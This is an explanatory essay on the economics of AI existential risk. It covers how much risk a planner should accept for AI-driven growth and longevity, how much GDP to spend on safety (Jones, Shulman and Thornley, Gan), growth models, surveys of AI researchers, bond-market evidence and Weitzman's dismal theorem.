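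The non-identity problem is a general objection to person-affecting views. Delaying AI by ten years would change who meets whom, and so which children people have. If the delay led to a worse world in 2100, the people living then could not complain that the delay had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. A person-affecting view can therefore allow us to create people with barely good lives instead of different people with wonderful ones. Elliott Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, notes that philosophers long considered this the most serious objection. A growing number now accept this implication, and others have developed wider person-affecting views that avoid it.

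Extinction is a serious concern even if we count only people alive today. Thornley and Carl Shulman have argued that these people's interests are enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

Existing people may also want humanity to outlive them, and a calculation meant to serve their interests should count that wish. If each person values humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of her own life, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 97 to 91 percent. It falls to 57 percent if she values survival as much as 1,000 extra years, and to 12 percent if she values it as much as 10,000.

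Nobody has measured well how much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for longer lives. Haggstrom expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for distant generations, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues. Participants generally didn't judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way, though more of them did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences.

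Bostrom discusses concern for others who are alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel. The wish for the world not to end doesn't cancel in this way. He agrees that people have this wish, but says it belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside.

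Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Haggstrom would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can work out how a choice would affect different interests without deciding who ought to make it.

### Who gains, and from which medicine

The best launch date differs greatly even among people alive today. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 5 years left to live should favour launching once the risk is below 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

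That argument would reverse if, as some people think, a life is largely complete at about seventy and further years add little. The young would then have the most to lose if a launch failed, while the old would gain little if it succeeded. Bostrom rejects this view because the treatments he imagines would restore health as well as prolong life. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

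Bostrom's case for the poor assumes that they would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cutoff would still be 77 percent, but the other nine would risk their lives for no extra years. He mainly considers how the launch date affects different groups and leaves aside which countries or individuals would benefit most.

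Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that people would then lose less by waiting. In the five-year scenario, if mortality fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He considers a sudden fall unlikely, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. But he doesn't put a probability on it, so his model can't show how long people should wait in the hope of such a breakthrough.

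### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Jones's planner is indifferent between the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, though Jones concedes that many people are not. With 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million either way. Bostrom's calculation also treats the two alike, and he says that the probability of doom could equally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By that arithmetic, killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would nearly break even.

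A planner can reject this indifference by giving extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this conflicts with another common aim, sharing risk fairly. If one of two people bears a 20 percent risk of death alone, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 and at most one person dies. If each instead bears an independent 10 percent risk, the expected number is the same and the risk is shared equally, but there is a 1 percent chance that both die. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and prefers the equal split therefore cannot also be averse to catastrophes.

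Fairness and aversion to catastrophe can conflict in a choice between the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. If the tenth who would die all live in one known region, fairness favours the gamble, which spreads the risk equally, while aversion to catastrophe favours the certain loss. Choosing the victims by lottery avoids this conflict because everyone then faces the same risk under either option.

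The strongest reason to treat extinction as worse is that real populations recover from smaller losses. In Jones's model, losing a tenth of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance of extinction only because the population stays a tenth smaller for ever. If the shortfall instead shrinks by 3 percent a year, losing a tenth of humanity is only as bad as a 4 percent chance of extinction at a discount rate of 2 percent, and as bad as a chance of about 1.4 percent at a discount rate of 0.5 percent.

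If a planner considers extinction three times as bad as Jones's sum implies, she should divide each of his cutoffs by three. The 29 percent cutoff for an AI that halves mortality then becomes just under 10 percent.

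## How much to spend on reducing the risk

The cutoffs so far treat the size of the risk as fixed, but a planner who accepts a risk can still pay to reduce it. She can calculate how much the reduction is worth from the value of a statistical life. At 10 million dollars a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. US output per person is about 85,000 dollars a year, so an average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid the risk.

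The 100,000 dollars protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so people could reasonably pay it in instalments. If the danger is 20 years away, instalments over those 20 years would be 5,000 dollars a year, or nearly 6 percent of income.

The value of 10 million dollars is estimated from much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies infer these values mainly from the extra pay workers get for risky jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used 11.8 million dollars, within a range of about 7 to 16.5 million. Scaling up to a risk of 1 in 100 distorts the result only a little. With γ = 2, a person would give up 5.7 percent of her consumption for life to avoid that risk, compared with 6 percent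 if the amount rose in strict proportion to the risk.

### Jones's spending rule

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns this reasoning into a rule for a safety budget. He assumes that someone will develop the AI in any case. A person with income *y* spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors have a future worth *V*, which she discounts by a factor β. She chooses *x* to maximise

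$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V$$

One more dollar for safety costs her *u*′(*c*) in consumption today. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), which is worth −δ′(*x*)β*V*. She should keep spending until the cost equals the benefit. Multiplying both by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives Jones's rule:

$$\frac{x}{c} = \underbrace{\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}}_{\text{effectiveness}}\times\underbrace{\delta(x)}_{\text{risk}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}}_{\text{value of life}}$$

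Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life covers all her remaining years and is measured in years of consumption. Jones divides 10 million dollars by US consumption per person in 2023, about 56,000 dollars, and gets roughly 180. (His earlier paper used a lower consumption figure, about 40,000 dollars.)

For a cautious estimate, he sets effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent. The rule then gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 percent, which is roughly the share of GDP to spend. With effectiveness this low, doubling the whole safety budget would reduce a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent.

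But effectiveness and risk both depend on how much people already spend, so the rule alone can't give an exact budget. To calculate one, Jones needs a curve that relates each level of spending to a level of risk.

### From 15.8 percent of GDP to nothing

He uses the curve

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

where δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent, money can remove half of it, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent.

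Even at that price, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. For the United States that is more than 4 trillion dollars a year, and it lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best budget, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
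| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The budget can also be zero. Jones approximates the condition for spending anything at all as

$$\xi\,T\times WTP > 1$$

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years, and *WTP* is the fraction of a year's income people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. After ten years a 40-year-old has 30 years left, and with discounting her life is worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing a risk of half a percent is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's income. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

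If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left-hand side would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24 percent. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.2 percent would recommend spending nothing, while one who puts it at 0.5 percent would recommend spending 8.3 percent of GDP.

This sharp drop depends partly on the shape of Jones's curve, in which the first dollar has only a limited effect. If risk fell with the square root of spending, the first dollars would be so effective that the best budget would always be above zero.

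Because the right values are so uncertain, Jones also solves the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The value of life ranges from 5 to 15 million dollars and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Within each range, every value is equally likely.

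Optimal spending on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulation runs. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, which is closer to what AI researchers say in surveys, the average rises to 20.7 percent. Jones's main conclusion, which he keeps in the published chapter, is that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under most assumptions.

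A government has to set one budget without knowing which run is closest to the truth, so the runs in which the best amount to spend is zero are a weak argument for spending nothing. With Jones's ranges, the best single budget is about 10 percent of GDP. Wasting some money if the risk turns out to be small does less harm than spending too little if it turns out to be large.

### The case without future generations

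All of these budgets count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should justify spending to reduce catastrophic risk in this way. They think that basing it on the huge number of people who might live in the future would require extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. Under cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

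They propose that the US government spend up to 400 billion dollars over a decade on reducing the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the spending would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

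At the Department of Transportation's lowest value, $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that is the benefit to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if we count only the benefits to them. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

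They also claim that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the interests of future generations. Jones's model offers some support for this claim. When he adds one future generation as large as today's population, the best budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67 to 0.56 percent.

Their case for AI spending in particular is less developed. They list costs of about 320 billion dollars, of which at most 10 billion is for AI safety and governance and most of the rest is for measures against pandemics. The reduction of 0.1 points is their judgement about the whole package. But even with their most cautious values, spending 10 billion dollars on AI safety and governance would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk over the decade by only about 1 in 65,000.

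### When no safety budget is large enough

Growiec and Prettner find that even a small probability of extinction justifies enormous spending on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing the AI at all. Much of this is again due to the very high value they place on life. Using their value of life for γ = 1.5 in Jones's cautious example raises the safety budget from 1.8 percent of income to more than half of income.

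Even unlimited spending may leave too much risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk never falls below 0.5 percent. That is well under the 4.9 percent cutoff from his earlier model but above the 0.28 percent cutoff for Growiec and Prettner's planner with γ = 1.5, so that planner would not go ahead at any level of safety spending.

Jones's 15.8 percent is therefore the right budget, on his assumptions, for a society that will have the AI anyway. If the society could still refuse the AI, the planner would also have to compare the remaining risk with her cutoff.

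### Several catastrophes at once

Reducing the risk from AI also competes for money with reducing other threats. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society can't assess catastrophes one at a time, because paying to avert one changes how much averting the others is worth.

Suppose AI and an engineered pandemic each have a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, and society can eliminate either threat by permanently giving up 10 percent of its original consumption. With the utility function 7 − 1/*c* and consumption of 1, expected utility is 5.762 if society does nothing. Eliminating one threat raises it to 5.771, so either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Eliminating both lowers it to 5.750, which is worse than doing nothing, because the first project leaves people poorer and giving up the second 10 percent therefore hurts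 them more.

Averting one catastrophe can also make it more valuable to avert another. If AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone next year, preventing a pandemic ten years from now would be worth half as much as it would if AI were safe, because half the time nobody would be alive to benefit.

Shulman and Thornley's package would barely reduce consumption, since 400 billion dollars over a decade is only about 0.14 percent of US GDP over that period. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety alone would reduce it much more. With γ = 2, giving up another dollar would then hurt about 41 percent more, so some pandemic programmes that would otherwise pass the test would fail it.

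### What the money would buy

All of these budgets depend on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, which nobody has measured. Jones's baseline value is a guess, and his simulations cover cases ranging from spending that is useless to spending that is almost completely effective.

Better evidence might lower the best budget for safety, even if it showed that safety spending is more effective than assumed. If the spending were thirty times as effective as in Jones's baseline, the best budget would be about 2.3 percent of GDP, because a smaller sum would remove most of the risk that spending can remove. If it were thirty times less effective, the best budget would be zero.

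Money also can't quickly produce experienced safety researchers. If their number is fixed for the next few years, a much larger budget would mostly raise their pay. Governments could train more people, but that would help little if the danger came within five years.

Computing power, or compute, may be easier to buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A government could therefore pay to run safety research on other chips, although the leading developers' share may grow. Outside researchers would still need the developers' permission to study their unreleased models.

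### Current spending and the division of compute

It is hard to establish how much companies spend on safety. Publications are a poor guide because companies publish little of their work on frontier models, as a commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* objected.

The best recent figure on safety spending comes from Anthropic, which estimated from approximate labels that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in a single week (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic spent 5.56 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had been for research, 6 percent would come to only about 1.3 billion dollars a year at that rate, not counting salaries. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending 100 billion dollars, which is a third of 1 percent of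 US GDP and about 75 times as much as Anthropic's 1.3 billion.

Since a company can't expand its stock of chips quickly, Gan asks how it should divide the ones it has. In the baseline, 50 percent of compute goes to research on more capable models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. AI in this scenario takes 18 months to advance from automating coding to surpassing top experts, and there is a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of it. Gan takes that probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate.

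If customers get 11.5 percent less service over those 18 months than they otherwise would, the company can devote nearly 15 percent of its compute to safety research throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58 percent. For the same loss to customers, it could instead start with more than a third of its compute on safety research and return to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level. That lowers the chance to 51 percent, because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger.

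This plan removes about a third of the risk and costs customers the equivalent of about two months of one company's services. Jones's planner spends more than a year and a half of GDP to remove a third of the risk. The two models describe different dangers, but such a large gap suggests how freely economists can choose what to assume about the effectiveness of safety work.

The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. In Gan's baseline, each unit taken from there reduces the hazard 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed when capability research ends. If they would get more than about 64 percent of all compute at that point, they lose less if the extra safety compute is taken from them now.

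The answer changes if capability research already uses more than 64 percent of compute, because a small cut to that research then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that the company should take compute for safety from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

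Gan, too, has to assume how productive safety research is, and chooses a value at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as that, taking compute from capability research would reduce the hazard less than taking it from customers would. People would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and researchers would learn too little in the extra time to make up for it.

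## How large the gains and the risks might be

Jones chose 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk as illustrations. A planner making a real decision needs better figures. She can estimate growth using models fitted to past data, but she has little besides surveys of experts for estimating the risk, though some economists also look for evidence in bond prices.

Her risk aversion determines how much the growth figure matters. The table repeats Jones's calculation for other growth rates, with ordinary growth and the discount rate both at 2 percent and mortality unchanged.

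| Growth with AI | Cutoff with log utility | Cutoff with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% |

With γ = 2, it matters a great deal whether AI brings growth of 2.5 or 10 percent, and economists disagree about which to expect. An increase from 10 to 30 percent hardly matters.

### Why growth might explode

In the models that allow explosive growth, machines take over the work of having ideas. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describes the extreme case, in which machines do all research, with the equation

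$$\dot{A} = K A^{\varphi}$$

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, $\dot{A}$ is how much it grows in a year, and *K* is the stock of machines. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. (It has nothing to do with the φ in Jones's model of safety spending.)

Suppose *K* grows in step with *A*, because better ideas make the economy richer and a richer economy builds more machines. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to $A^{\varphi}$. If φ is positive, each discovery raises the growth rate, and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. With φ = 0.5, this takes 100 years if *A* initially grows at 2 percent a year, and 20 years if it initially grows at 10 percent.

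If φ is negative, growth slows down unless machines take over the production of goods as well. If they do, machines can build more machines without people, and growth explodes even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Since no actual economy can reach infinity, the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model, such as energy or land, ran short.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a condition for research on AI itself. Making AI models more capable improves each automated researcher, but the number of researchers grows only if the models also become more efficient to run. If that number stays fixed, growth can't remain exponential in this type of economic model. Progress also slows if the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly.

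### Why weak links might hold growth back

US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while electrification, antibiotics and computers arrived. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that AI could well raise this rate but that "weak links" will delay the gains. These are essential tasks that are hard to automate. For example, people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but someone still has to decide what to compute.

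How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

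Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer, the figure in Jones's May 2026 slides. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes a larger example from the journal version of the essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent.

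The formula gives a 19 percent gain in GDP when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double. Both figures are for the case where displaced workers stay idle. If all of them could move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people and machines already there, GDP would be about 2.4 times as large even with σ at 0.2. The 19 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on σ, which is uncertain, and on what office workers do after AI takes their jobs.

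Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of weak links to US data. They find that machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, and that most past growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have missed 87 percent of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023.

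If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then reaches 13 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and one of its main inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in which year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

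Some readers find even the fast simulation too slow. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if firms automate tasks fast enough.

### From Acemoglu's estimate to the scenarios of 2026

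In the best-known low estimate, from 2024, Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), his total for the ten years was at most 0.66 percent, and less than 0.53 percent once he allowed for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

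By September 2026, an effect close to Acemoglu's had become the low end of the range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, compares three scenarios for 2030. AI makes US GDP 1.6 percent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 US adults, whose median answers about AI imply roughly the substantial scenario.

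Jones is an author of both the paper in which growth is 2.5 percent in 2075 and the paper in which it could be 15 percent in 2030. Both papers treat tasks as complements, and Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. The papers differ mainly in how fast AI takes over tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, an assumption about the technology that does not come from economic theory. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, some forms of feedback between research and automation, and catastrophic risk.

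Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at programming won't build houses, but it could help a criminal attack the financial system.

Such a delay lowers the acceptable risk. If the planner has γ = 2 and faces the one-off risk now, but growth rises from 2 to 10 percent only after 20 years, the highest risk she will accept falls from 4.9 to 2.3 percent.

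### What AI researchers answer when asked about extinction

Economists take their estimates of extinction risk from surveys because there are no past cases to study. Jones cites a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. AI Impacts, the research group that runs this series of surveys, published the fourth round in September 2026 with answers from December 2024.

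The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes how AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent answered, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

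The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The median answer to the main question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but opinion may have moved less than this suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few change their minds. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents had already answered at least 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

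Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the extinction questions favours the idea. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The high completion rate largely rules out bias from people giving up halfway, but not bias from people who never opened the survey, who were about nine in ten of those invited to the latest one.

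Another pair of questions in the same survey shows how much wording can matter. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why they differ by 56 years. Answers about extinction are probably not much more reliable.

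Other surveys seem to contradict these results because their questions were different. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misuse that is happening now.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave 10 percent, but for a much smaller disaster. They estimated the chance that, without further safeguards, AI will kill over a million people or cause over 100 billion dollars of losses within five years. A single hurricane can cause losses that large.

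People chosen for their record as forecasters give much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. A planner with a cutoff of 4.9 percent would go ahead at either figure but refuse at the 10 percent from AI Impacts. Part of the gap arises because the tournament asked only about extinction, and only up to 2100.

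### What the answers are good for

These surveys show that serious concern is common among AI researchers and that they disagree widely, but they can't show that the median estimate is close to the truth. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of pandemics or of how governments respond to a crisis. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10 percent within a decade reasonable, says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

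Repeating a number also makes it look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine-tenths of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The models probably learned the figure from published polls, so their agreement adds no evidence.

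A planner who trusts the 10 percent estimate still can't put it directly into Jones's models. The estimate covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and the risk from all future AI instead of from one decision. Respondents presumably also allowed for the safety work they expect, but Jones's spending model needs the risk without any such work, which would be higher.

Researchers could also ask people directly whether the risk exceeds what they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. The sample is small, at 111 people (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), and comes from one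 profession. But these respondents compared the risk with the most they would accept, which the AI Impacts question doesn't require.

### What interest rates might reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a different test in 2023, which they developed in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. If investors expected either from AI, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. In the standard model the rate is

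$$r = \rho + \gamma g + h$$

where ρ is the pure discount rate, *g* is expected growth in consumption and *h* is the annual hazard of extinction. With γ = 2, an expected rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent adds 16 percentage points to the rate. A hazard of 1 percent a year adds 1 point.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared long-term real rates with growth forecasts across countries and found that the two tend to move together. They had less evidence on how danger affects rates, mainly earlier studies in which people who feared nuclear war or an early death saved less. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, in the next few decades.

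One objection is that markets may be wrong. An investor who foresees extinction can't collect winnings afterwards. She can borrow and spend more before it happens, but one person's spending barely affects the world bond market. Expecting fast growth might also *lower* interest rates if people think it will come with mass unemployment. Workers who fear for their wages save more, even when average incomes are about to rise.

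The test is also weak at the probabilities that survey respondents give. If investors see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone 20 years from now, the yield on a 30-year bond rises by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 10 percent chance that growth jumps to 10 percent in that year raises it by about 0.28 points with γ = 2. Yields move by that much for ordinary reasons. At a 50 percent chance, the increases would be 2.3 and 1.7 points, which would be much harder to miss. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but we can't tell from them whether investors see a 10 percent chance of it.

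In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at shorter periods and found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, though more saving by worried workers could also explain the fall.

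Over a longer period, yields on thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds have risen, from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to roughly 2.5 percent for much of 2025. Larger government deficits could explain this, as could corporate borrowing for data centres. A rise in real rates also doesn't show whether investors expect extinction or a boom, since either expectation would raise them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

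The size of a disaster is uncertain as well as its probability, and the largest disasters can dominate the calculation even when they are very unlikely. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which he applied to climate change. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman showed that when people are risk-averse and the tail is fat enough, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost everything to avoid it. He argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when we have to infer the spread of outcomes from limited data.

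With utility of 7 − 1/*c*, the calculation is short. Let consumption be 1 today, and let it fall after a disaster to some level between 0 and 1 with density

$$f(c) = k\,c^{k-1}$$

The chance that *c* falls below a level *x* is then $x^k$, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected value of 1/*c* is *k*/(*k* − 1), which is 11 at *k* = 1.1 and 101 at *k* = 1.01. It is infinite when *k* is 1 or less.

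If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the planner would permanently give up 9 percent of consumption to remove that chance when *k* is 1.1, and 50 percent when *k* is 1.01. At *k* = 1 she would give up any amount short of everything. Yet the three distributions are too similar for any conceivable data on AI disasters to distinguish them. The chance that a disaster pushes consumption below 1 percent of today's level is 0.63 percent in the first case, 0.95 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third.

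William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is very fat, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society cannot learn of the danger and act in time. The condition on utility implies that people would give up almost anything to avoid the tiniest chance of having nothing to consume. People don't behave that way, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they drive or cross a road.

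The example supports him. At *k* = 1.01, over 95 percent of the expected value of 1/*c* comes from consumption levels below 1 percent of today's US average, or about 560 dollars a year. If consumption can't fall below that floor, the expected value is 4.7 at *k* = 1.1, 5.5 at *k* = 1.01 and 5.6 at *k* = 1, so the shape of the tail hardly matters. Someone still has to choose the floor, but lowering it tenfold only raises the value at *k* = 1 to 7.9. Weitzman knew that a floor makes the loss finite. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life and thought the answer would remain very sensitive to it.

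### Why extinction is a smaller loss than poverty

The infinite loss in this example comes entirely from people who survive. Extinction has a utility of zero, so an average American would lose only the 6 she has today. A disaster with *k* = 1.1 is worse, because it leaves an expected utility of 7 − 11 = −4. The planner would therefore rather have everyone die than face this disaster, and hardly anyone would agree with her. Her preference follows from the formula, which treats life on less than a seventh of average US consumption as worse than death.

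In Jones's models, extinction is a finite loss because the most an average American can lose to AI is the rest of her life. Jones values that at about 180 years of consumption, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 1.8 years of consumption. The loss would still be finite if he included future generations, unless he counted infinitely many of them without discounting.

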